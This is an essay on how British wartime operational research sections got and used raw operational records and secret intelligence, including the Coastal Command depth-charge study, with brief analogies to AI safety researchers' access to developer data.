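# Wartime operational analysts' access to raw operational records and secret intelligence, and comparable access for AI safety researchers

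## What operational research sections did and what records a headquarters held

Operational research is the scientific study of past operations to improve future ones. The British developed it for the Royal Air Force (RAF) just before and during the Second World War. Operational research sections (ORS), groups of mostly civilian scientists attached to a military headquarters, did the work. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), traces the name to the air exercises of 1938 and, tentatively, to A. P. Rowe of the radar research station at Bawdsey. In the United States, Morse and Kimball (1950) defined the subject as a scientific way of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control".

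Scientists had designed weapons and instruments for the armed services for decades, but the members of an ORS studied operations. They might take the records of six months of air attacks on submarines, count what had happened, try to explain the result from the known performance of the weapons, and then consider whether different tactics would do better. The physicist Patrick Blackett described this procedure in a 1941 note, which the Air Ministry history reprints. He thought the counting alone was worthwhile because operational staffs quite often did not know what their own operations were achieving.

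The analysts' counting depended on raw operational records, which are the reports, logs, charts and photographs that people make during or just after an operation, before anyone has summarised them. The armed services withheld these records from most other scientists, including many who designed the equipment. The situation in AI is similar. Developers hold unreleased models, logs of what their deployed systems did, and files on what went wrong, and many AI safety researchers work elsewhere. Studying which access made which wartime findings possible can help show what equivalent access would be for people who study AI systems.

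### The commands and their scientists

The RAF in Britain had separate commands, each with its own headquarters and commander-in-chief and one main job. A command controlled several groups, a group controlled several stations, and squadrons flew from the stations.

Fighter Command, at Stanmore, defended the country against air attack. Its scientists came from Bawdsey in the summer of 1939 and concentrated first on the filter room, where staff turned reports from the coastal radar stations into a single track for each formation of aircraft. The reports often disagreed. In one early case, the height readings for a lone German bomber conflicted badly, with at least one direct reading of 5,000 feet. The scientist on duty settled on 18,000, and fighters found the bomber at that height as it neared the Lincolnshire coast. From October 1939 the section analysed almost every failure to intercept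 a daylight raid. By 1943 it had 63 scientific officers.

Coastal Command protected convoys, hunted German submarines (U-boats) and attacked enemy shipping. Blackett became its commander's scientific adviser in March 1941 and headed its ORS from June. The section never had more than about 25 members, who came from many scientific fields. HistoryNet quotes a recruit who counted eight physiologists and biologists among them.

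Bomber Command attacked Germany, mostly at night. Its operational research section started in September 1941 under B. G. Dickins, who had already spent a year writing monthly reports on German night tactics and bomber losses. The commander-in-chief wanted to know how to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. By 1944 the section had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants. According to the Air Ministry history, it had access to all information about past operations.

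The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, took Blackett from Coastal Command in January 1942 to build a similar group. He and his colleagues advised mainly on the U-boat war, but also on gunnery, mining and radar. They worked from London and occasionally visited the fleet. They answered directly to the Vice-Chief of the Naval Staff, according to The National Archives' *Admiralty* catalogue entry.

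None of this was large. In March 1945 the RAF's commands at home and overseas had 200 scientific officers on operational research between them.

### From the crew to command headquarters

A bomber crew first gave its evidence by talking to an intelligence officer after the flight. In one airman's account, RAF Pathfinders' *Debriefing after the Peenemünde Raid, 17/18 August 1943*, the men sat down with the officer after nearly seven hours in the air. In a short interview, they told him about the raid, the defences, the weather and any aircraft they had seen shot down.

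The officer recorded a returning crew's answers to questions about its flight on a sortie raid report, a standard Bomber Command form that all the operational groups used from April 1942. Headquarters changed the questions as the needs of its branches, particularly the ORS, changed, and quickly dropped unwanted ones to spare tired crews and overworked officers. The analysts therefore influenced what the squadrons recorded and also had the right to read it.

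The Air Ministry history prints an example, for a Halifax bomber of 102 Squadron that attacked Munich on the night of 2 October 1943. It gives the bomb load, the special equipment aboard and the pilot's experience (thirty operations in his first tour and eight in his second). The crew bombed at 21:31 from 18,000 feet, on a heading of 52 degrees, aiming at the centre of a cluster of green marker flares because they could see no red ones at that moment. They had lost 2,000 feet of height to severe ice on the way and arrived several minutes late. They believed that anti-aircraft fire had damaged an engine 40 miles short of the target. Over Munich, incendiaries, presumably from another British bomber above, had hit the port wing. One bomb stuck in its rack, and they got rid of it half an hour later.

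The report went from the squadron to the group, and then to Bomber Command's headquarters. The officer telephoned anything urgent, such as a sighting of enemy ships, straight to the group, and those items never appeared on the form. Anyone who later had only the forms, even the complete set, would have concluded that bomber crews saw no ships worth reporting.

At headquarters the ORS plotted the reports of a raid on a chart so big that its users called it the "Table-cloth". Each column stood for one minute of the raid, and each half-inch square for one aircraft. Coloured symbols in the square showed what the crew had aimed at and whether the section had been able to plot the aircraft's position from its photograph. The photographs mattered because crews over a burning city on a dark night were unreliable about their own position, so even their unsummarised reports could be wrong. The chart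 let the analyst see which aircraft had gone wrong, at what minute, and which markers were burning at the time.

The same flight was also recorded elsewhere. Each squadron kept an operations record book, with one form summarising events and another detailing each sortie, and stations, groups and commands kept their own. The National Archives warn that the accuracy of these books depends on who compiled them. Their *Air Ministry* catalogue lists 4,612 Bomber Command files, including some from after the war. These give an idea of what the command's headquarters held: orders, raid reports, bomb raid sheets, studies of losses and interceptions, group summaries, and logbooks from station operations rooms and control towers.

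Many of those records were summaries, which can mislead even when everybody has been careful. When Dickins studied attacks by German night fighters, he had a return for each operation, Form Z, which condensed the forms that squadrons filled in after landing and gave the number of bombers intercepted and attacked. These numbers were unreliable because Form Z was compiled immediately and was necessarily incomplete. He could get final figures only by checking it against the combat reports that crews had to write after every interception.

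Gaps in records can be filled, but condensing the records causes a worse loss, because whoever writes the summary determines, usually without meaning to, which questions can be answered later. A nightly summary might reduce the Munich report to "one Halifax, attacked primary target, returned damaged." That would be accurate, but "damaged" would cover both German gunfire and British incendiaries, which call for different remedies, and the ice, the lateness and the missing red markers would be gone. Someone at headquarters who wondered a month later whether late aircraft suffered more could not find out from any number of such lines.

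### Records, intelligence and compartmentalization

All the material so far is operational record: what one's own side did and saw. Intelligence is what one learns of the enemy, from prisoners, reconnaissance photographs, intercepted radio and so on. In practice the two arrived mixed together. An intelligence officer questioned the bomber crews, and their answers included what they had seen of German fighters. A four-page paper on a Berlin raid of February 1944, which the 

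A document described in the IBCC Digital Archive's *No 100 (S.D.) Group* entry gives the number of British aircraft from each group and the German airfields that took part in the defence. The aircraft numbers came from the RAF's own records, but no bomber crew could have supplied the information about the airfields.

The services guarded some intelligence far more closely than combat reports because its theft would have done more damage. If the Germans had stolen a decrypt, they would have learned that the British were reading their cipher, and they could have changed it. A stolen raid report would have given them details of one night, much of which they had seen themselves.

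They did so through compartmentalization, which means restricting each secret to named people who need it for their work, whatever their rank or general clearance. A junior scientist can therefore know a secret that a senior officer does not. Compartmentalization also explains why staff at the technical establishments, who designed secret equipment, could not, as Blackett observed, in general have the data from an operations room. Access to one secret gives no right to another, so an analyst could read every combat report in his command and know nothing of Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy signals.

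### Two successes against four

A problem in Blackett's note shows what the analysts needed from the files. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in operations over some period A scores two successes and B scores four. The problem is to decide whether B is really the better weapon.

Blackett gave no worked answer, but he named the tool, the Poisson distribution. It gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the average for the period is m, the chance of exactly x events is

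e^(−m) × m^x ÷ x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x (0! counts as 1). Take a weapon that averages 3.6 successes in a period. The formula gives no successes 2.7 per cent of the time, exactly one 9.8 per cent and exactly two 17.7 per cent. The weapon will therefore turn in two or fewer in about three periods out of ten, with nothing wrong with it at all.

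Now suppose that A really is 50 per cent better and that crews used both weapons equally often. A then averages 1.5 successes for each one of B's, so any given success has a 40 per cent chance of being B's. Out of six successes, the chance that B produced exactly four is 13.8 per cent, exactly five 3.7 per cent and all six 0.4 per cent. The worse weapon therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of producing at least four of the six.

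The operations are therefore only weak evidence against the department's calculation. If the weapons were equally good, B would do at least this well 34 per cent of the time. Ten times the evidence in the same proportion, 20 successes against 40, would be strong evidence against the calculation, because equally good weapons would produce a result that lopsided less than once in ten thousand times.

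All of this depends on A and B having been used equally often, which the six successes cannot show. The analyst needs an exposure count, the number of flights, attacks or tasks in which the event could have happened. Say that crews made 20 attacks with A and 60 with B. Then A succeeded in 10 per cent of its attacks and B in 6.7 per cent, and A is exactly 50 per cent better, as calculated. The analyst therefore needs records of failures as well as successes, though people are slow to write failures up.

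Even a proper rate can mislead if A's crews happened to fly in worse weather. Analysts can correct for this by going back to the individual reports, as Bomber Command's section did when it compared losses on similar raids against similar targets in similar weather. But splitting the reports this way leaves fewer cases in each group, so chance affects the results more, and a total of six successes is hardly worth sorting by weather. Analysts therefore have a practical reason to want every report rather than a sample or a table of totals.

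A headquarters' own files sometimes lack the exposure count. The Air Ministry history puts Allied shipping losses in 1941 at 2,171,754 tons, with an average of 24 U-boats at sea, which comes to about 7,540 tons per U-boat per month. During 1942 the figure was nearer 4,000. This rate indicates how well each U-boat was doing, which total losses alone do not show. The Allies could count their own lost ships, but the British had to get the number of U-boats at sea from intelligence.

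## Entering the operations room, and the commander's control of reports, 1939 to 1943

The radar scientists from Bawdsey came to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore in the summer of 1939 to help run its warning system, and they saw its records because the work required them. At the time, only two or three RAF officers understood radar, and everyone else who did was a civilian at Bawdsey.

In 1938 a team under E. C. Williams worked out how to combine the reports of several radar stations. A second team, which included G. A. Roberts, sat in the operations rooms of the fighter groups and watched the controllers use the results. According to the Air Ministry history, Hugh Dowding, the commander-in-chief, asked to keep Williams's team permanently after its work in the 1939 exercises. His senior staff officer, Keith Park, pressed Bawdsey to release the second team. H. Larnder, a communications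 engineer, took charge of both teams. The arrangement also helped Bawdsey's staff, who wanted to know how their sets behaved in use so that they could design better ones.

### The watch in the filter room

The scientists began in the filter room. An early radar station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but an error in its bearing could misplace the aircraft by as much as 20 miles. The filterers, who combined the stations' reports into tracks, therefore relied on the distances. In effect they drew an arc around each of two stations and took the crossing as the aircraft's position. This worked well with one formation, but with three, the arcs around one station could cross the arcs around the other in nine places off the coast, and only three of those would mark real formations. The filterers then had to use the poor bearings to reject the other six.

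The scientists kept a continuous watch in this room, and the section recruited more civilians to fill the rota. The officers who supervised the filtering had little training in it or in radar, so the scientists on watch taught them. The scientists also tried to distinguish poor operating from permanent defects in a station. Height readings caused the most trouble. At first a station could measure height unambiguously only for aircraft between about 1½ and 6 degrees above the horizon. Neighbouring stations often disagreed, and a station quite commonly gave a definite height for an aircraft too low for it to measure. The scientists taught the filterers some elementary probability and how to reject obviously bad readings, and sometimes they filtered the heights themselves.

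Radar operators also had to estimate how many aircraft a formation contained. Whenever they could, the scientists and filter officers checked these estimates with the Observer Corps, whose members watched from the ground, or, for British aircraft, with their home airfield. They could not have learned from the radar plots alone how often the operators were wrong.

The section made records as well as reading them. It compiled informal reports on each day's activity around the coast, which included criticism of individual radar stations and the results of any fighter action. The filter officer dictated the reports to the stations during the night watch, and a copy went to the Air Ministry.

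Some of the scientists' contributions depended on which officers worked nearby. German aircraft laying mines off the Thames estuary flew below 2,000 feet, where radar could track them only intermittently. On one of the earliest occasions, the scientist on watch told the Naval Liaison Officer in the adjacent operations room that the aircraft might have dropped their mines where the tracks faded. The Admiralty acted on this at once and got results, and it soon wanted the information regularly, although the tracks were far from an infallible guide.

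In the late summer of 1940 mass raids sometimes overloaded the whole system, and the section had to find the weakest links. The scientists tested how much traffic the radar operators could handle, then tested the tellers who passed the plots on and the plotters who received them. Meanwhile, colleagues in the filter room made their own observations. Someone at only one end could have seen that plots were going missing, but not where. The scientists' report listed the system's deficiencies, and its many recommendations included moving the filtering from Stanmore to other headquarters. According to the commander's despatch in The Gazette, that change was not complete until September 1941 because so many telephone lines had to be rearranged.

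From late 1940 the section also compiled a nightly analysis of the fighters sent up against German night raids. It counted sorties, attempted interceptions, detections by the fighters' own radar, sightings and combats, and divided the figures by type of enemy activity and state of the moon. Each count gave the number of opportunities for the next, so a reader could tell whether the fighters were failing to find the bombers on radar or finding them but failing to see them. The figures went as high as the Prime Minister's Night Air Defence Committee.

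The section nominally belonged to the Air Ministry, but Dowding's successor, Sholto Douglas, insisted that it answer to him for its work. The sections at Coastal and Bomber Commands later answered to their own commanders in the same way. Under this arrangement, a commander could open his command's files to the scientists, but he also had a say in who read what they found there.

### Blackett's argument from secrecy

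Blackett's *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), his case for putting scientists into headquarters, came out of a talk to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941. It led to his appointment at the Admiralty from 10 December. He was trying to persuade a service that had not yet set up a section of its own, so each step of his argument is worth checking.

The analysts' data are the contents of an operations room, such as signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records. Secrecy generally prevents the services from giving such data to the technical establishments, so the analysis, if anyone is to do it at all, "must be done in or near operation rooms".

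Blackett's conclusion does not quite follow from his premises. They rule out the technical establishments, but not a guarded office elsewhere, where a few cleared scientists could read copies. Secrecy favours making few copies and moving them short distances, because any extra copy could be lost, but the services already took that risk. Bomber squadrons sent raid reports to command headquarters every time they flew, and Stanmore sent daily reports to the Air Ministry. Blackett's naval group later worked from London, so the Navy had to send him its records.

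Urgency does not support the argument either. The typical study in the note uses records from the previous six months, and Blackett wrote that a section would not usually concern itself with "hot news". An analyst doing such a study can wait a day for a courier to bring the attack reports.

Elsewhere in the note he gives better reasons for being near the operations room, and they have little to do with secrecy. The services put new weapons into use almost untested, so he thought they should treat the first few months of use as an extension of the trials. An analyst at headquarters could then connect the staff who used a new weapon with the people who had designed and tested it. He could sometimes persuade the controllers to arrange particular operations to settle a doubtful point, such as which pattern of anti-submarine sweep worked better. He could also join the discussion when the command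 decided what new equipment to ask for, before anyone had wasted effort on a device that was impossible or that nobody needed. In each case the analyst could affect what happened next, including what evidence would exist, which he could not do from copies that reached him afterwards.

In the early days of Coastal Command's section, contact between the scientists and the air staff was patchy, and nobody from the section attended a meeting where it was decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry history describes the decision as almost certainly a mistake, because the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war. Sending the scientists papers afterwards could not have let them take part in the meeting, though their presence might not have changed the decision.

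Secrecy meant that the analysts had to be among the people the services trusted with the records, but it did not determine where they should work. Blackett needed his other arguments for that. He also did not want the section to become a bottleneck, and he thought direct contact between the technical establishments and the operational units was generally essential, even with a section in place.

### The move to Garston

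In 1943 Fighter Command came close to testing whether its section needed to be at headquarters. The section moved for a short period from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, a few miles away. There it was separated from the operations and intelligence branches, and according to the Air Ministry history its work "soon fell below standard". It later rejoined headquarters, by then called Air Defence of Great Britain.

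Arthur Harris, the commander of Bomber Command, had written that scientists did better when they shared the life of the command than when they came for short attachments. The history presents the episode as proof of this, but it is weaker evidence because the section had other troubles, any of which could have lowered the standard of its work even if it had never left Stanmore. Larnder left in 1943 to head Coastal Command's section, Williams went to lead one in north-west Africa, and new sections elsewhere took many more of the staff, so that the number of scientific officers fell from 63 in 1943 to 34, with 25 assistants. The section had also taken on so much statistical work that it had added many staff who were less scientific and, according to the history, had tended to lose its best research qualities.

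The verdict on Garston is also a single sentence, with no count of reports or of recommendations that the staff adopted. The decline there is evidence that copies are not enough only if the files still reached the scientists. Otherwise it shows only that analysts do poor work without records, which nobody doubted. A quick recovery after the return to headquarters would have suggested that the location caused the decline, rather than the staff, but the verdict does not mention one.

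Still, the episode makes it a little more likely that distance did harm, though it doesn't show how much. The trouble began soon after the move, whereas a section dilutes its staff gradually. The move to Garston also cut the section off from the branches that could explain the records to it.

### Larnder's terms for frankness

Access to the records came with conditions. On 9 June 1943 Larnder, by then at Coastal Command, wrote a memorandum on how his section should prepare and circulate its reports. In the memorandum, which the Air Ministry history reprints, he described serving its command as the section's "absolute and paramount duty". The commander-in-chief decided the nature and scope of the section's activities.

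In return, the scientists could word their criticism forcefully and take up almost any subject in a draft meant only for the command. Larnder compared this to the privilege of a court jester, who could tell the king things that would have been treason from anyone else. He wanted his staff to use the privilege occasionally and never abuse it.

This frankness applied to drafts, though, and a draft had to be reviewed before it could circulate. A scientist first sent it to the branch it most concerned, with a suggested list of readers, and asked that branch to draft a covering letter. Once they had agreed on the wording of the report and the letter, both went to the commander-in-chief or, in his absence, the Senior Air Staff Officer. The section could stencil and circulate the report, even within the command, only with his approval. Larnder also advised his staff to work with the officers concerned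 from the start, so that the officers would have little to add at the end except their agreement.

There were good reasons for this. An officer who flew the operations might know why a figure looked odd, and a commander was more likely to act on a report that his staff had already accepted. But the practice also gave officers an early chance to soften reports that criticised them.

Reports for outside readers normally needed a covering letter from the air staff. Larnder told his scientists that they had failed if the letter did not generally support their findings, because they had not convinced their own command on an important point. This standard gave them a strong motive to argue well, but it also meant that a correct finding the command rejected was unlikely to reach anyone else with the command's backing.

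Larnder told the section how to handle a study that showed the best way to use a piece of equipment but also showed that the command had consistently used it badly. Other commands should learn the best way, but he saw no good in telling them about the failure. The section was to rewrite the report so that outsiders could not work it out.

Hiding a command's failures in a report is difficult because they are often the evidence for the advice. Suppose crews searched for U-boats with a radar set, using one method on 300 flights and another on 100, and made six detections with each. The success rates are 2 per cent and 6 per cent. A reader who sees the counts can tell that the command used the less successful method on three flights out of four. He can also tell that the evidence for the second method is promising but not conclusive, because if the methods were equally good, the second would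 still make at least six of the twelve detections about 5 per cent of the time by chance. To hide the failure, the section has to remove the counts. An outside reader then sees only an instruction to use the second method, and cannot tell whether it rests on twelve detections or twelve hundred. AI evaluators' reports can lose evidence in a similar way when a developer's publication terms control which results they may print.

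Outsiders may also need to know about the failure itself. Aircraft carried IFF (identification friend or foe), a set that answered a radar signal automatically so that the station could recognise a friendly aircraft. When Fighter Command's section checked an early version in July 1941, 73 per cent of the aircraft that the stations could see responded, a figure that the Air Ministry history describes as almost certainly flattering. Two years later the section investigated an improved version and found that some sets were faulty, but that crews had equally often failed to switch the set on or monitor it. Operators on the ground also sometimes missed responses. A designer who received only the instructions for using IFF properly, and did not know that crews were forgetting to use it, might have spent months looking for an electrical fault.

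Fighter Command's section was similarly candid. It had criticised the improved IFF from the beginning, and it correctly predicted the system's weaknesses in an internal memo to the command's Chief Signals Officer. A scientist can say in a private memo that an expensive new system will disappoint. But aircraft of every command were supposed to carry this system, and the other commanders had as much use for the warning as Fighter Command did.

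Reporting privately to a commander did not guarantee that analysts would be frank with him. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked in that section's bomber-losses group, recalled that its head, Dickins, never told Harris anything he did not want to hear. Dyson also thought the command's secrecy was aimed mostly at scientists like Blackett, rather than at the Germans. Wakelam's (2006) *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* argues that Harris and his senior subordinates relied on their scientists' advice in many important decisions, and credits Harris with more intellectual flexibility than most historians do. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a commander can rely heavily on advice that his adviser has trimmed to suit him. Dyson was also speaking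 more than fifty years later, and he may not have known everything Dickins told Harris in private. But if he was even partly right, Bomber Command kept its files from outside critics and still did not get much candour from its own analysts.

The bargain seems easier to justify in 1941 than in 1943. In 1941 the sections were new, and a commander who expected other headquarters to read about his mistakes might well have refused to open his files. By the middle of 1943 several commands at home and overseas had sections, often studying the same equipment, and each could have learned from the others' failures. The scientists had also earned enough trust to ask for more. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious compromise of circulating the counts without naming the command, though with so few commands readers would often have guessed which one it was.

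### The Operational Research Centre

The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre, which dated from October 1941, distributed each section's reports to other British sections around the world and exchanged information with similar organisations in the United States. Larnder wanted outside circulation to go through the Centre as far as possible, because its staff knew the correct channels and watched over security. The Centre sent reports out very widely unless a command asked for limits.

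The Centre could do little about the problem that Larnder's rules created. It helped more people read about the commands' successes, but not much about their failures, because it circulated only the reports that a command had agreed to release. Larnder expected many of these to need no changes, but before release his section was to rewrite any that would have exposed the command's own failures. The Centre had no authority over the sections, which answered to their own commanders. If a commander wanted only certain people to read a report, the Centre could refuse it to everyone else.

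It also did not bring the sections together for long. The National Archives' *Operational Research Committee* catalogue entry lists minutes of 21 meetings between October 1941 and January 1946. These are presumably the Air Ministry meetings that, according to the Air Ministry history, ceased after February 1943 and resumed in January 1945. If so, the committee met about every six weeks while it was active, but did not meet for almost two years, including during the Normandy landings.

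The lack of central direction slowed the spread of useful work. At Coastal Command, C. Gordon worked out schemes for planning flying and maintenance together, which considerably increased flying hours and saved a great deal of manpower without reducing the total effort. Nobody had wished to hide this success, but the Air Ministry began to extend the schemes to the rest of the air force only after Gordon joined its scientific staff at the beginning of 1944. Sending reports to other headquarters was evidently much less effective than giving somebody the job of getting them adopted.

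Henry Tizard, who had chaired the pre-war committee on air defence, pointed out in the summer of 1943 that the Air Ministry was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The physicist George Thomson took up the post that November. In January 1944 a Deputy Directorate of Science replaced the Centre. It kept the Centre's work of circulating reports and added a few scientists who could investigate problems for the ministry.

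Findings moved more freely down the chain of command. Blackett wanted squadrons to receive reports for their crews to read, unless secrecy prevented it. Fighter Command's headquarters published its section's reports and helped pass the results on to pilots, according to *Papers of Jack Plymen*, Archives Hub's description of a wartime scientific officer's archive. A crew could therefore learn of findings from its own headquarters that a scientist in another command might never hear about.

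Analysts probably carried much of their knowledge with them when they moved between commands. Fighter Command's section supplied the heads of every later RAF section at home and overseas except Bomber Command's, which Roberts joined as second-in-command. Someone who had spent two years with Stanmore's records already knew how crews misused their equipment, even if official reports left it out. Senior scientists also met on the Prime Minister's committees, and during 1943 a few of them met semi-officially at the Royal Society. Not everyone had such contacts. Dyson recalled that he and his colleagues at Bomber Command had "absolutely no communication with Blackett", and he read Blackett's work only much later.

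## Coastal Command's attack reports and the depth-charge study, 1941 to 1942

At Coastal Command, Blackett's section could read crews' reports of their attacks on U-boats. In 1941 E. J. Williams, one of Blackett's first recruits, used these reports to work out why the attacks almost always failed. Williams (not the E. C. Williams of Fighter Command) was a physicist who had spent a year with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, he had joined the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough in 1940 to develop ways of detecting submerged U-boats from the air.

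### What a crew reported

Two documents from later in the war show what an attack report contained. The first, U-boat Archive's *U-Boat Attack Assessment Form*, concerns an aircraft escorting convoy HX 231 in a rough sea with one mile of visibility. The crew saw a surfaced U-boat a mile away and attacked along its track from 50 feet, but three depth charges failed to release and the one that fell landed about 60 feet to the side. By the time the aircraft had circled back, the U-boat was diving. The crew dropped four more charges, 90 feet apart, while 20 feet of the U-boat's stern still showed. The centre of this stick (the line of charges dropped in one pass) fell about 180 feet ahead of the swirl in the water. The crew then saw a patch of dark oil ten yards across and a black object that might have been a man.

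The second document, U-boat Archive's *Precis of Attack by Liberator Aircraft "D" of 311 Squadron*, summarises a rocket attack close to the Spanish coast in 1943. It has headings for the weather, the type of patrol, the first contact, the direction of approach, the points where the rockets entered the water and any evidence on the surface. The entry under "Time of Release" reads "While U-boat was on the surface" rather than giving an hour of the day. The 1941 reports must have held the same information in some form, because Williams built his study on it.

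### Judging whether the U-boat had sunk

The U-boat Assessment Committee, not the crew, decided whether an attack had sunk a U-boat, after comparing the evidence. The Liberator's crew had seen no result except that the U-boat slowed down. The committee concluded that their third salvo had damaged it. Because the Germans had abandoned the boat near the shore after attacks by three aircraft, the committee assessed it as known sunk and gave this aircraft half the credit.

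Few attacks ended so clearly. A submarine could look unharmed when it was damaged, and nobody could inspect a German submarine that had escaped. In 1942 an aircraft attacked the British submarine *Talisman* by mistake. Philip Joubert, who had taken over Coastal Command in June 1941, heard that the submarine had carried on to the Mediterranean "quite undisturbed" and cited the case as proof that his depth charges were useless. The historian Colin Baxter quotes the Admiralty's reply that the charges had fallen across the stern while the submarine was 47 feet down, and that the repairs would take at least 14 days.

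The committee's totals were nevertheless good. A post-war comparison, *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-Boats and the Results Revealed*, counts 604 German U-boats that the Allies had assessed as sunk or probably sunk, by ships as well as aircraft, against 643 on the German list of losses. The totals agreed partly because errors cancelled out. Some U-boats assessed as probably sunk had survived, and others given a lower grade had sunk. Individual verdicts of "probably sunk" were much less reliable. From July 1940 to March 1941 the assessors counted 13 U-boats as sunk and seven as probably sunk, and the Germans lost 13.

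### Counting the seconds out of sight

Williams's study covered 215 attacks up to May 1941, according to Baxter, though it ran to August according to the Air Ministry history. The assessors had judged about 1 per cent of the U-boats definitely sunk (about two), 2.5 per cent probably sunk (about five) and another 15 per cent damaged to some degree (about 32). Given the record of "probably sunk" verdicts in those months, the true success rate was probably nearer 1 per cent than 3.5 per cent.

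The command could have learned from a table of these results that its attacks were failing, but not why. Weak explosive, poor aim and a wrong depth setting could each have led to only two sinkings in 215 attacks, and two sinkings were too few to distinguish between these causes.

For both failed and successful attacks, Williams tallied whether the crew could still see the U-boat when they attacked and, if not, how long it had been out of sight. In about 40 per cent of the attacks, it was visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Yet crews usually set their depth charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, unless they used a one-second delay.

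Lancaster University's *Choosing the Depth* explains that the planners chose the deep setting by estimating how long a U-boat had to dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion, and how deep it would be by then. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, a popular account, puts the average time out of sight at about 50 seconds and the diving speed at 2 feet per second, which comes to 100 feet.

Very few U-boats had been out of sight for close to the average of 50 seconds. If the 40 per cent in Williams's first group had been out of sight for an average of 5 seconds, the rest would have averaged 80 seconds and reached 160 feet. A charge exploding at 100 feet would have been too deep for the first group and too shallow for the rest.

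The long-submerged U-boats were poor targets at any depth setting. At 6 knots a submarine covers about 500 feet in 50 seconds, and the aircrew cannot see which way it has turned. The 250-pound depth charge had a lethal radius of only about 15 to 20 feet, meaning that it would almost certainly sink a U-boat within that distance. Crews knew the positions of visible U-boats much better, but their charges exploded too far below the boats. A charge that explodes at 100 feet with a lethal radius of 20 feet cannot sink anything shallower than 80 feet, and a U-boat diving at 2 feet per second needs 40 seconds to reach that depth.

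Williams estimated that a U-boat that was partly visible or had just submerged was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than 15 seconds. He attributed the poor results largely to "too much attention having been given to the long submerged U-boat".

His count relied on crews' estimates of seconds made during an attack, so the 15-second dividing line is imprecise. But crews would seldom be wrong about whether they could see the U-boat when they released their charges. The argument relied on the committee's verdicts only to establish that successes were rare.

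Other people had noticed the depth-charge problem before Williams. A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked, and according to the Air Ministry history the air staff also knew that surfaced targets mattered most, but the settings stayed the same. Williams replaced "many" with a figure and worked out what it implied, and an Admiralty committee accepted his report that summer. The figure may have persuaded people who were not persuaded by the earlier paper, although the U-boat threat had also become much worse since 1939. A review published by the Naval Submarine League is therefore only partly right to count the problem among those that the analysts found for themselves rather than received from the operational staff.

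### The lethal radius and the cube

The section also wanted a more powerful charge. It calculated that a 20 per cent longer lethal radius would raise the chance of a kill by nearly 75 per cent. The explosion is lethal within a sphere, and the chance that a U-boat lies partly inside it varies with the sphere's volume, which grows as the cube of the radius. Since 1.2 cubed is 1.73, the gain is 73 per cent.

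The rule assumes that the U-boat could be anywhere in a space much larger than the sphere, which is reasonable for one that has dived out of sight. For a surfaced U-boat, the gain also depends on how far beneath the hull the charge explodes. If the charge explodes much too deep, a 20 per cent larger radius makes no difference.

Extending the lethal radius by 20 per cent was also harder than the Admiralty expected. Lancaster University reports that the Admiralty thought the power of an explosion fell in proportion to distance, while the section found that it fell more nearly with the square of the distance. By the section's rule, the explosive would have to be 44 per cent stronger, rather than the 20 per cent implied by the Admiralty's rule. Changing the depth setting therefore looked more promising than improving the filling, but the section pressed for both.

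### Who saw whom first

The same records showed how the U-boats were escaping. The section went through all sightings up to May 1941 and sorted them by what the U-boat was doing when the crew first saw it. Nearly 40 per cent were already diving, and another 20 per cent had only the periscope showing. The section concluded that at least 60 per cent had seen the aircraft first.

The periscope cases are weaker evidence for this than the diving ones. U-boats then stayed submerged as much as they could in daylight, so some of those seen at periscope depth may have dived hours earlier for other reasons. But aircrews could not report the U-boats that saw them coming and dived before they were spotted, so the true proportion could still have been above 60 per cent.

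The analysts inferred from the weather that U-boats were detecting aircraft mainly by sight. Of the U-boats that were still visible when attacked, crews had found nearly 30 per cent in visibility of under two miles. Such weather was much less common than that, so it was evidently making it harder for the U-boats to detect aircraft.

Better lookout from the aircraft would produce more sightings, but only slightly more attacks if the U-boats continued to see the aircraft first. One member of the section nonetheless toured the stations to lecture on regular scanning, and invented a support to take the weight of binoculars off an observer's arms. The section also worked on aircraft camouflage. The standard underside was matt black, but No. 15 Group had already asked in the spring of 1941 to try light blue, so the scientists were encouraging an idea that had come from the people flying the aircraft.

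They could explain why even light blue was too dark. A lookout on a U-boat generally saw the underside of the aircraft against an overcast sky. The only light on that underside came up from the sea, at about one-twentieth of the intensity of the sky behind it. Even a perfectly reflecting surface would look dark, so white was the best available choice. By the end of 1941 the command had painted the undersides and sides of its anti-submarine aircraft white. *Operations research* (2019), a blog history, reports a forecast that the white paint would increase the number of U-boats attacked and sunk by 30 per cent for the same number of sightings. The forecast is hard to check against later results because white paint and shallow charges each made the other more effective. A U-boat whose lookout saw the aircraft later was more likely to still be on the surface when the charges fell.

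### Photographs against the crews' estimates

Williams had used the part of the reports that crews were likely to get right. Crews were much worse at judging where their charges had landed. They claimed errors of about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side, and the air staff accepted these figures. If their aim was that good, the U-boats must have been escaping because the weapon was too weak. By the end of 1942 the air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the scientists wanted a larger number of small ones.

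Photographs taken during attacks settled the argument about aim. An analyst could project a photograph back through a lens of the same focal length as the camera's, tilt it until the horizon was level, and obtain a plan of the attack. The scale was the least reliable part of the plan, because nobody knew the aircraft's height accurately enough to calculate it. The analysts instead estimated the scale from something in the picture, such as the U-boat or the spacing of the explosions. They found aiming errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and about half that to the side.

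When the section plotted all the sticks of depth charges on one diagram, they centred on a point about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Pilots were following tactical instructions to aim ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell, but they were aiming too far ahead. No single crew could have discovered this from its own attacks because, according to Baxter, a crew made on average one attack in 500 hours of flying.

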